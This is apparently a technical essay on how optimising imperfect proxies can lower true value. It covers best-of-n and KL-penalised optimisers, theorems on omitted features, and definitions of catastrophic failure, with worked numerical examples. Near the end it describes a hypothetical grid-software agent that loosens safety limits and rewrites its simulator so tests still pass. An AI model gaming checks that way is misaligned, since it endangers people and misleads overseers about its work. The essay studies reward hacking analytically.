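Under proxy A, the restricted optimiser's budget runs out early, at a proxy score of 0.792 and a true value of 0.603, nearly twice the base value. Best-of-n reaches the same proxy score at about n = 9, with a true value of 0.678, and the KL-penalised maximiser reaches it at a β of about 0.16, with a true value of 0.666. At that score, all three have moved about 1.2 nats from the base distribution, and the restricted optimiser has the lowest true value. It looks safest in the table comparing the three optimisers only because it stops at this point.

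With larger budgets, all three would do harm. The restricted optimiser would fall below the base if t could exceed about 4.8, and the KL-penalised maximiser would do so if β fell below about 0.04. Without limits, each would put almost all its probability on e, which is worth 0.1. Proxy A is therefore harmful under only some of these optimisers because of the budgets Wahi chose.

Proxy B has no such safe range. Best-of-2 returns output a three quarters of the time, which lowers true value from 0.3085 to 0.179, and best-of-4 lowers it to 0.051. The KL-penalised maximiser already lowers it to 0.281 at β = 1. The restricted optimiser sets t to a negative value, which makes output a more common, and at its full budget it lowers true value more than the KL-penalised maximiser does. Keeping an optimiser away from rare outputs does not protect against an error on a common one.

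### How often can true value turn?

Under best-of-n, average true value rises and then falls with one proxy, and declines from the start with the other. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four shapes, including these two. Its main theorem covers a class of methods that includes best-of-n. Under these methods, for any true value function that is bounded and never negative, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

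That claim is too general. Suppose there are four outputs, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001 from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Average true value is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.92 for best-of-8, 0.095 for best-of-1,000 and almost 1 for best-of-100,000, so it changes direction twice as n increases. For best-of-n, the average can change direction at most as many times as true value does when the outputs are listed in order of proxy score.

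In Wahi's example, true value rises and then falls in that list under either proxy. Under proxy A the list reads 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, and the average also rises and then falls. Under proxy B the list reads 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0, but the base distribution already produces the last output half the time. The average would peak at a value of n below 1, so anyone who samples sees only the decline.

The number of turns matters to a designer who wants to stop at the peak. If true value turns only once, a search that finds it falling has passed the best setting. With two turns, true value may rise again after a fall, or a rise may be followed by a fall beyond the sampled range.

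### Larger reachable sets

Wahi proves a narrow version of the intuition that a more flexible optimiser is more dangerous. The *gap* of a distribution is its average proxy score minus its average true value. If one optimiser can reach every distribution that another can, its largest gap is at least as large as the other's, because it can also reach the distributions that produce the other's largest gap.

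The KL-penalised maximiser searches all distributions over the five outputs, including every distribution that best-of-n or the restricted optimiser can return. The largest gap in this full set is 0.90 for either proxy. Under proxy A, the distribution that always gives e has this gap, but the restricted optimiser can reach a gap of at most 0.189.

This result doesn't determine which optimiser will end with the larger gap. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised maximiser has a gap of 0.525 under proxy A, while best-of-4,096 has a gap of almost 0.90. The KL-penalised maximiser has the larger set of options, but its penalty led it to a less extreme outcome.

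A larger set of reachable options can even lead to a better result. Suppose an optimiser starts at an option with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 5, and the only alternative has a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 3. A full maximiser would choose the alternative and lower true value from 5 to 3. If it could also reach an option with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of 9, it would choose that one and raise true value to 9. The worst available result would still have a true value of 3, but the maximiser would no longer choose it.

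The gap also differs from harm. Measuring it requires the proxy and true value to share a scale, and adding a constant to the proxy changes every gap without changing how the proxy ranks anything. The gap can also widen while true value stays the same. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

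### Distance does not rank optimisers

The optimiser that moves further from the base distribution doesn't always do more damage. Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, each with a base probability of one third. True value is 0 for all of them, and the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 0. Each of two optimisers can stay at the base or move to one other distribution.

| Optimiser | Alternative distribution | Distance from base | Largest gap |
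|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 nats | 0.333 |
| Near | 0.333, 0.4, 0.267 | 0.013 nats | 0.4 |

The far optimiser can travel about 20 times as far as the near one, but only by moving probability away from the output that the proxy overrates, so its gap is largest at the base. The near optimiser can take a small step towards that output, which gives it the larger gap.

No optimiser can do harm here, because true value is 0 everywhere. If the true values are instead 1, 0 and 1, the base has an average true value of 0.667. The far optimiser stays at the base because its alternative has a lower proxy score, but the near optimiser moves and lowers the average true value to 0.6.

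The five outputs are a less contrived example of the same thing. True value starts at 0.3085. Best-of-2 with proxy B moves only 0.165 nats and lowers it to 0.179, while best-of-8 with proxy A moves 1.11 nats and raises it to 0.680. A limit on KL divergence can still bound how much the average error grows, but it doesn't determine which of two optimisers will do more harm.

Distance may be a better guide in practice than these examples suggest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on judgements from a 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for true value. A single formula, based on KL divergence and the amount of training data, closely fitted the results for both best-of-n and KL-penalised maximisation. All the proxies learned from the same kind of data, so their errors may have been similar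 enough for distance to be informative. The counterexample shows only that distance is not guaranteed to be informative.

### What an optimiser can reach and what it finds

Best-of-n can return e for any n, but how often it does depends on how often e appears among the draws. The chance of drawing e at least once is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 4% for 8 draws and 35% for 87, and first exceeds one half at 139. If the base probability of e were one in a million, an even chance would take about 693,000 draws. The proxy would have the same flaw and best-of-n could still return e, but someone who never drew more than a few hundred samples would almost never see it.

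The result also depends on which features of the proxy an optimiser uses. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, whereas a KL-penalised maximiser uses the sizes of the differences between scores. Suppose we replace proxy A's scores with 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 1. The ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n's true value still peaks at 0.680 and stays above the base up to n = 86. But the KL-penalised maximiser now gives c almost no advantage over a, and gives e a large advantage over everything else. At β = 1/6, close to its best setting under the original proxy A, its true value is 0.170. It does harm at every finite β, however weakly it optimises.

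Experiments with language models also show that the choice of optimiser matters when the proxy is fixed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested two sampling methods on the same school mathematics problems, using the same imperfect reward model. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n, but did not fall with a more cautious sampler they had designed.

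Optimisers that learn step by step may fail to find good outputs even when those outputs are within reach. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied policy gradient, which relies on differences between the proxy scores of outputs the model is already likely to produce. If those scores are nearly equal, their variance is low and the model barely changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times higher.

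The result applies to any reward function, including true value and its negative, so a nearly flat proxy delays harm as well as improvement. Even a proxy that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be arbitrarily slow to raise true value. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could work better than training on the true reward. They also proved that the same proxy can be flat for one starting model and not for another, so a test on one model may be a poor guide to how quickly another will improve or go wrong.

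Another optimiser can also change the starting point by acting first. Wahi notes that many systems revise a prompt and then select among the answers it produces, so a prompt that makes a bad answer more common gives selection more chances to pick it. In the five-output example under proxy A, best-of-8 alone raises true value to 0.680. The restricted optimiser alone raises it to 0.603, but it also raises the probability of e from 0.5% to 10.8%. If best-of-8 then draws from this new distribution, it returns e about 60% of the time, and true value falls to 0.230, well below the original base. In this sequence, selection does harm from n = 6 instead of n = 87.

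## When does every optimiser that reaches the proxy's maximum do harm?

If all the states that maximise the proxy share a defect, every full maximiser will end up with that defect, whatever route it takes and whichever of those states it reaches. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that if a proxy omits some of the features that matter, and all the features compete for limited resources, full maximisation drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Whether true value also falls depends on how much those features were worth.

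### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. Each feature has a lower bound, and a cost function determines which combinations are attainable. Cost rises strictly with every feature, so more of any feature uses more resources. True value also rises with every feature. The proxy depends on only some features and rises strictly with each of those. Cost, true value and the proxy are all continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps.

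Neth illustrates the model with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and a state is attainable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra point of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Raising happiness from 2 to 3 uses 4 of the 20 units, and raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8. The highest attainable true value is about 6.64, at x = y ≈ 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness (x) alone. The proxy is highest at about (4.25, 0), where beauty uses 1 unit, the least it can, and happiness uses the other 19.

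In the model, a full maximiser may follow any path that stays within the attainable states and converges to the proxy's maximum. The path may waste resources, wander, or even lower the proxy for a while.

### Why unmentioned features end at their minimum

The proof assumes that the sequence converges to a state where some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound, and derives a contradiction.

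1. The limit of the sequence is itself attainable, because the attainable set includes its own edge. Its proxy score is the highest possible, because the proxy is continuous.
2. Lower the unmentioned feature slightly, keeping it above its bound. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on this feature.
3. The cost has now fallen, so there are resources to spare.
4. Use some of them to raise a feature that the proxy does depend on. Cost is continuous, so a small enough increase is affordable.
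5. The proxy score is now higher than the supposed maximum, which is impossible.

In Neth's example, the state (4, 2) uses the whole budget of 20. Lowering beauty from 2 to 1 frees 2 units, enough to raise happiness from 4 to about 4.17. Lowering beauty to 0 frees one more unit and raises happiness to 4.25, at which point there is no beauty left to trade for happiness.

Neth notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described the idea informally. Russell warned that a system optimising a function of some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Under the theorem's assumptions, the system always does this.

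### Every path and every tie

The proof does not depend on where the optimiser starts or how it reaches the maximum, so the theorem covers a hill climber, a random search and a planner that jumps straight to the answer. It also holds when several states tie for the top score, because every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in all of them.

In another example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system that recommends content affects four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero and the proxy is the square of revenue plus the square of engagement quality, many states tie for the highest proxy score of 100. Diversity and well-being are zero in all of them, but true value varies. It is 10 in the state with revenue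 of 10 and engagement of 0, and 14 in the state with revenue of 6 and engagement of 8.

But the first tied state has a true value of 10, and the second 14. If the system started with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 5 each, its true value was 12. Every full maximiser destroys diversity and well-being, but only those that reach the first state do harm.

### When is minimisation bad?

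Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that their result "may not even be suboptimal", because a minimised feature may not have been worth the resources it used. In the earlier example, where x and y share a pool of 20 and the proxy is x, fully maximising x reduces y to 0. This does harm if true value is x + 2y, but gives the best possible outcome if true value is 2x + y.

An argument against full maximisation therefore needs a further premise about what the unmentioned features contribute. Neth proposes two.

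*Minimal Balance* holds if every attainable state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. When it holds, no full maximiser can reach any of these states, because full maximisation minimises all the unmentioned features. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed pool of resources. A proxy represents only some of these people, and a good bargain would not leave all the others with nothing.

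*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state in which that feature is minimised is worse than the start. Every full maximiser then does harm. Neth motivates this condition with Chesterton's fence, the principle that you should not remove a fence until you know why someone put it there. The present state may be far from ideal, but it has some balance that people would miss.

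Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. A best state is at least as good as the start, and the start is better than any state in which the feature is minimised, so the feature is above its minimum in every best state. The reverse does not hold, because a poor starting state may be worse than one in which the feature is minimised.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm under every full maximiser, but it isn't necessary. Suppose all four features of the recommendation system start at 4, with a true value of 16, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Full maximisation sets revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and the other two features to zero, so true value falls to about 14.1. But Actual Balance fails here, because true value is 17.3, better than at the start, when only well-being or only diversity is zero and the other three features are about 5.77 each. The condition compares the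 start with states that minimise one feature and may leave the others above their minimum, while by the theorem full maximisation minimises all the unmentioned features. It would be enough for the start to be better than every state in which all the unmentioned features are minimised.

### How much structure does true value need?

Neither condition requires a precise measure of true value. Minimal Balance depends only on which attainable states are best, so it still holds after any change to the true value function that leaves the same states best. Actual Balance depends on which states are worse than the start, so it still holds after any change that preserves the ranking. Neth adds that the ranking may leave some pairs of states uncompared.

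For example, someone might think that value cannot grow without limit, and replace x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1. With the function Neth uses, the state (3, 3) is worth 0.998 instead of 6, and the proxy's maximum is worth 0.986 instead of 4.25. The fall is now tiny, but it is still a fall, and both conditions still hold. (The compactness condition, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to prove that losses can be arbitrarily large, fails for such a function.)

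### Two starting points

In the example of happiness and beauty, a full maximiser ends at (4.25, 0) wherever it starts. If the starting state is (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25, so every full maximiser does harm, but if it is (2, 2), true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so none does. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, because the best state includes beauty, but Actual Balance holds only when the starting state is (3, 3).

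The paths show what happens before the end.

| Path | True value |
|---|---|
| (3, 3) → (3.58, 3) → (4, 2) → (4.25, 0) | 6 → 6.58 → 6 → 4.25 |
| (2, 2) → (4, 2) → (4.25, 0) | 4 → 6 → 4.25 |
| (2, 2) → (2, 0) → (4.25, 0) | 4 → 2 → 4.25 |

On the second path, the optimiser raises happiness using spare resources, then starts taking resources from beauty, which is overoptimisation without harm. On the third path, the optimiser destroys beauty before it has any use for the resources, so true value halves and then recovers. The optimiser would have done harm if it had stopped at (2, 0), but does none if it continues.

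Actual Balance fails from (2, 2) because only 8 of the 20 units are in use there, and there is little beauty to lose.

### Optimisers that stop short

The theorem describes only the limit of the sequence, and full maximisers may take any length of time to get near it, a problem Neth acknowledges. Without further assumptions about the path, the theorem does not give a number of steps after which harm begins.

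A threshold on the proxy score can sometimes show whether an optimiser does harm. In the example, no attainable state with happiness above 4 has a true value of 6 or more. So from (3, 3), any optimiser that stops with happiness above 4 does harm, even if it never reaches 4.25. From (2, 2), any optimiser that gets happiness to at least 4 does no harm, because even with no beauty the final state is worth at least 4, the value of the starting state.

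If happiness is still below 4 when the optimiser stops, the outcome depends on the path it took. On the worst paths, a large loss in an unmentioned feature accompanies a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), constructs a path where the mentioned feature rises at a small rate ε while the unmentioned feature falls at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, beauty falls from 2 to 0 in the time it takes happiness to rise by 0.02, so true value falls from 4 to 2.02. If the agent might behave like this, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

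Because that conclusion is pessimistic, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an efficient agent. It goes to a state only if no other attainable state scores at least as high on the proxy while changing at least one feature less and no feature more. An efficient agent that starts at (2, 2) follows the second path in the table, because it can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty. It does no harm at any budget. An efficient agent that starts at (3, 3) follows the first path, and does harm once happiness exceeds 4. So the optimiser's efficiency affects whether a small budget is safe, but not whether an unlimited one is.

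### What would it be worth to avoid the proxy?

The ideal proxy loss, measured from the best state, is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 for either starting point. The actual proxy loss, measured from the start, is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative loss is a gain. Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss. The actual loss never exceeds the ideal loss, because the start cannot be better than the best state.

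Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether it is worthwhile to find out what true value is and maximise that instead. In this example, doing so is better than maximising the proxy if finding out subtracts less than 2.40 from the value achieved. But doing nothing is also an option. Suppose finding out subtracts 1, so maximising true value yields a net 5.64. This beats the proxy's 4.25 from either starting state. It also beats doing nothing from (2, 2), which is worth 4, but not from (3, 3), which is worth 6.

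These definitions assume that a single state has the highest proxy score. When several states tie, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true value. For the recommendation system that starts at 12, that state is worth 10, so the actual loss is 2, although a maximiser that reached the best tied state would gain about 2.1.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is short because its assumptions are strong. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the requirement for functions to rise strictly with each feature was "doing a lot of work". The reviewer paraphrased the theorem as saying that if moving in one direction always leaves more room to gain in others, an optimal agent will move in that direction as far as it can.

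The requirement on cost is the most important. If beauty required no resources and could take any value from 0 to 3, lowering it would free no resources for happiness. A full maximiser would raise happiness to about 4.32 and could leave beauty anywhere in its range. Starting from (3, 3), where true value is 6, true value could end anywhere from 4.32 to 7.32, so only some full maximisers would do harm.

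An unmentioned feature can also raise the proxy. Suppose that staff who have d days off a week can write at most 5 − (d − 2)² papers a month. Someone who maximises papers would give them two days off rather than none, because exhausted staff write less. This still does harm if true value is the number of papers plus twice the number of days off, since going from 4 papers and 3 days off to 5 papers and 2 days off lowers true value from 10 to 9. So minimising an unmentioned feature is not necessary for harm, nor is it sufficient.

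For every full maximiser to do harm, there must also be room for the proxy to rise. A school judged on its pass rate has nothing more to gain once every pupil passes, so it has no reason to cut music lessons further. A similar problem arises when a feature comes only in whole units. If a paper takes 10 hours and a department has 25, it can write two papers and still have 5 hours for teaching, too few for a third paper. In both cases, some full maximisers spare the unmentioned feature and others don't.

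The requirement that true value rise with every feature is less important. Neth points out that the proof never uses it, so the theorem also covers a proxy that is correlated with true value. Suppose only x matters, and the proxy is a correlated feature, y. If both use resources, fully maximising y drives x to its minimum. The correlation disappears because the optimiser has taken the resources that x needed.

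The optimiser must also be able to make the relevant trade-offs. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the model assumes an agent that can do any task, while designers build and test AI systems for specific ones. A narrower optimiser might maximise the proxy within its own domain and leave everything else alone. This is consistent with the theorem, because such an optimiser doesn't reach the highest proxy score attainable in the whole world. The theorem is therefore less informative about narrow systems than about general ones.

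The model also leaves out any influence on the world other than the optimiser. A funder might restore teaching as fast as a department cuts it, or a natural disaster might lower true value while the optimiser is raising it. Neth concedes that a lack of control could prevent minimisation, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

Finally, the model assumes that the result of each action is certain. Neth suggests replacing each feature with its expected value, which preserves the theorem but ignores how features vary together. Suppose true value is the lower of happiness and beauty. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) has expected features of (2, 2), so the model would give it a value of 2, even though both outcomes are worth 0.

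### Proxies that include every feature

If a proxy includes every feature, the optimiser can't ignore any of them, but the weights can still be wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature that matters. They define an optimiser as any procedure for which, as its power increases, the average proxy score never falls and the results concentrate ever closer to the highest score. They ask when every such optimiser will eventually reduce average true value to a given level or below.

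Their answer depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can increase unless another decreases. If the attainable set is bounded, some proxy of this kind will lower true value to the given level or below under every optimiser if and only if the frontier contains a state whose true value is at or below that level.

In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst states on the frontier are its two ends, which are worth 4.25. So fully maximising a proxy that rises with both features can't do harm starting from (2, 2), though with some of these proxies it can starting from (3, 3). The table shows the state that full maximisation reaches when the proxy gives beauty a weight of 1 and happiness a larger weight.

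| Weight of happiness | Final state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 3 | (3.91, 2.32) | 6.23 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 9 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), the proxy can overweight happiness by a factor of up to 4 without doing harm. At a factor of 19, the effect is the same as leaving beauty out of the proxy. Adding a feature to a proxy helps only if its weight is high enough for the optimiser to spend resources on it. Cross and colleagues make the same point with an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Their theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

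### Neglect without abandonment

Employers face a version of this problem when an employee has several tasks, some of them hard to measure, and pay depends only on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when good measures of output are available and employees respond strongly to incentives. A fixed wage gives employees no reason to take effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

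In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems. They also draw on a 1992 paper by the economist George Baker, which showed that incentives distort effort when the performance measure is imperfectly correlated with the real objective. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. Each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The agent partly shares the designer's values, so it is not a pure proxy maximiser. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour, and the agent gives each unevaluated quality 1 − λ times its true weight.

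Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into each unevaluated quality than the designer wants, and strictly less if both the agent and the designer would give it some effort. Total value is below the best achievable. To see the size of the effect, suppose two qualities are equally important, each equals the square root of the hours spent on it, and the agent has 100 hours. The evaluation covers one quality and weights it correctly.

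| λ | Hours on evaluated quality | Hours on unevaluated quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shares the designer's values) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1 (maximises the evaluation only) | 100 | 0 | 10 |

At λ = 1 the agent abandons the unevaluated quality, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. At any smaller λ, the agent neglects that quality without abandoning it. This neglect produces a positive ideal loss but not necessarily harm, because ideal loss is measured against the best achievable result. Moving to 80 and 20 hours is an improvement if the agent previously spent 36 hours on each quality, for a true value of 12, but does harm if it previously spent 49 hours on each, for a true value of 14.

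Wang and Huang also claim that an evaluated quality will get too little effort if the evaluation gives it less than its true weight, but their own model contradicts this. Suppose the evaluation gives the evaluated quality a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 0.9 and 0.5, and it spends about 76 hours on the evaluated quality, more than the ideal 50. Effort depends on how the weights compare with each other, so an underweighted quality can still get too much if the evaluation omits others.

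The distortion is smaller when one kind of effort improves several qualities. For example, careful reasoning may improve both accuracy, which the evaluation covers, and coherence, which it doesn't. Wang and Huang argue that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect.

They expect coverage to worsen as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that checks five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. They conclude from this that distortion must grow as well, but their proof compares an agent only with the ideal and doesn't establish that lower coverage always means greater distortion. To test this, they propose giving the same model more and more tools and measuring qualities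 that the evaluation leaves out, but they report no results.

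## When is the failure catastrophic, and can true value fall without catastrophe?

True value can fall without catastrophe. In the example of happiness and beauty, a full maximiser of happiness that starts at (3, 3) lowers true value only from 6 to 4.25. How large the loss could become depends on how far the neglected features can fall. Whether a loss is catastrophic also depends on the definition, since researchers use "catastrophe" for outcomes as different as an unlimited loss and a return to the starting level.

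### Losses without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that full maximisation minimises every unmentioned feature, and they also proved a theorem about the size of the loss. In Neth's notation, optimising a proxy is *x-costly* if the limit of true value is at or below the number x under every full maximiser. True value may therefore approach x from above without reaching it. x can also be higher than the starting true value. From (2, 2), where true value is 4, maximising happiness is 4.25-costly even though true value rises.

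The theorem is about a condition called *Compactness*. It concerns the set of states that the cost function allows and whose true value is at least some chosen level, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Compactness holds if, for every choice of level, this set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in one direction, you must eventually run out of resources or push true value below the chosen level.

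The example of happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness. Happiness can't exceed about 4.32, however little beauty there is, because 2 to the power 4.32 uses the whole budget of 20. Beauty must therefore be at least about −4.32 in any state worth 0 or more, and similar limits apply at every other level of value.

The theorem keeps the cost function and true value fixed and lets the lower bounds vary. In Neth's wording, Compactness holds if and only if:

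- for every proxy that omits some feature, and for every level x,
- there is an unmentioned feature and a threshold r such that
- if that feature's lower bound is below r, optimisation is x-costly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's original version guarantees a threshold for every feature the proxy omits, not just for one. The two versions agree when the proxy omits only one feature, as in the example, whose thresholds are easy to calculate.

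| Level x | Optimisation is x-costly if beauty's lower bound is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |

We choose the lower bound to match a level x that has already been given. If we fixed the world first, including its lower bounds, we would be making the much stronger claim that optimisation in this one world is x-costly for every x, so true value falls without limit.

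The theorem does not imply this, and in this model it is false. True value rises with every feature, so it can't be lower than when every feature is at its lower bound. If neither happiness nor beauty can fall below −1,000, true value can't fall below −2,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sometimes write as though they had proved the stronger claim. In their introduction, they say that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy from any initial state eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off, and they don't mention lower bounds there.

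Their recommendation system, which they present as meeting the theorem's conditions, can't produce unlimited losses either. Its resource use is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. A full maximiser would therefore leave diversity at zero, however far below zero it was allowed to go.

Neth gives an example where Compactness fails. The cost function allows any state with x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit taken from x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximising y therefore gives a true value of 10 if x can't fall below 0, and 20 if x can fall to −10. But if x were the proxy instead, true value would fall without limit as y's lower bound fell. So when Compactness fails, the theorem's conclusion is false for some proxy but may still hold for others.

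### Is Compactness the right condition?

Neth thinks that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if lower bounds were low, and they may not be. A maximiser that starts at (2, 2) does harm only if beauty can fall below about −0.26. Beauty can't fall below 0, so the maximiser does some good. How reassuring this is depends on the feature. A city can't have fewer than zero parks, but it is less clear that suffering has a limit.

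Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true value function that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 contains every state that the cost function allows. This set stretches to infinity, because the cost function always allows lowering a feature. Neth finds the exclusion implausible, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Unlimited value scales also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

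Neth's S-shaped version of true value shows what Compactness does not capture. The table gives the final true value under each function when an optimiser fully maximises happiness. The starting state, (3, 3), has a true value of 6 under the first function and 0.998 under the second.

| Lower bound of beauty | Final value, x + y | Final value, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0.986 |
| −2 | 2.30 | 0.909 |
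| −4 | 0.32 | 0.579 |
| −10 | −5.68 | 0.003 |
| −100 | −95.68 | almost 0 |

On the second scale the loss can't exceed 0.998, so it cannot be unlimited. True value still falls in every row, almost to nothing if beauty can reach −10. The two functions rank all states the same way, and the optimiser ends in the same state under both. Only the first function satisfies Compactness, so whether the condition holds depends on the scale as well as on what happens to the world.

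A small change to Compactness would answer this objection. If true value V has a lower limit m that it never reaches, we can require the condition only for levels above m. The logarithm of V − m ranks states exactly as V does but has no lower limit, so the original theorem applies to it. A low enough lower bound then brings true value as close to m as we like.

This repair doesn't answer the objection that actual lower bounds may be too high for harm to occur. Neth's Balance conditions avoid both problems, because they refer to actually attainable states and don't need an unlimited scale.

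### The worst attainable outcome

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for cases where average true value falls towards minus infinity, which can't happen on a scale with a lower limit. Cross and colleagues also use the word for scales that have one. They call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if it takes average true value to η or below under every optimiser, and simply catastrophic if η is the lowest value that true value can approach.

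Like the level x in x-costly optimisation, η can be above the starting level, so an η-catastrophic proxy need not be harmful.

Cross and colleagues illustrate full catastrophe with a railway junction, where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one makes a needless turn, depending on which train turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that is wrong only about the crash, which it scores as 1, is catastrophic.

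In this model, scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. If people regard no state as perfect, an error about one state can always be enough for catastrophe, as long as states differ in value. But if going straight were worth 1, the wrongly scored crash would only tie with it, and a full maximiser might choose either. For every optimiser to cause the crash, the proxy would have to be wrong about both states. In general, if states have at least three different true values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more states than there are perfect states.

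The worst attainable outcome may not be very bad. If the only options are worth 9, 8 and 7, a proxy that leads every optimiser to 7 is catastrophic by this definition. The same limitation applies to the strong failures defined by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which average true value falls to its minimum. A definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" needs an independent standard for how bad an outcome is.

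### An ignorant agent and an agent with an arbitrary goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) bases its standard for catastrophe on two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a humanoid robot is controlled by an untrained neural network with random settings. It will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. Now suppose the robot is superintelligent and understands its environment perfectly, but its goal is set by an untrained network. It will do everything it can to produce whatever outcome the network happens to score highest, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours.

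These cases correspond to two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the highest average true value a policy can have when chosen without any information about the environment or the true goal. The *primordial value* is the highest average true value that can result from fully maximising a reward function chosen without that information.

An invented example shows how the first can exceed the second. Suppose the robot has 1,000 policies, of which 990 lead to the same harmless outcome, worth 0.9, and the other ten lead to ten different outcomes, each worth 0. Nobody can tell in advance which of the 11 outcomes is the harmless one. A policy picked at random is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, on average. A maximiser with an arbitrary goal is equally likely to aim for any of the 11 outcomes, so its average is 0.9 ÷ 11, or about 0.08. The ignorant robot does better because almost all of its policies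 lead to the harmless outcome.

Marklund and colleagues call average performance catastrophic if it is below a *safety threshold*, which can be anywhere between two limits. The upper limit is the contemporary value. The lower limit is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true value when an agent maximises the uninformed reward function. In the robot example, the limits are about 0.21 and 0.89.

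A catastrophe in this sense is not the worst that could happen, since an agent that maximised the negative of true value would typically do much worse than one with an arbitrary goal. It can even be mild, because if the threshold equals the contemporary value, a slight average loss is catastrophic.

The main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of power cuts, and rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted.

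### How much does a designer have to specify?

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns the amount of information that the proxy contains about true value, measured in bits. A designer who describes a goal in a message of k bits can't convey more than k bits of information about it. The theorem says that average true value can reach the safety threshold only if

information ≥ D ÷ a.

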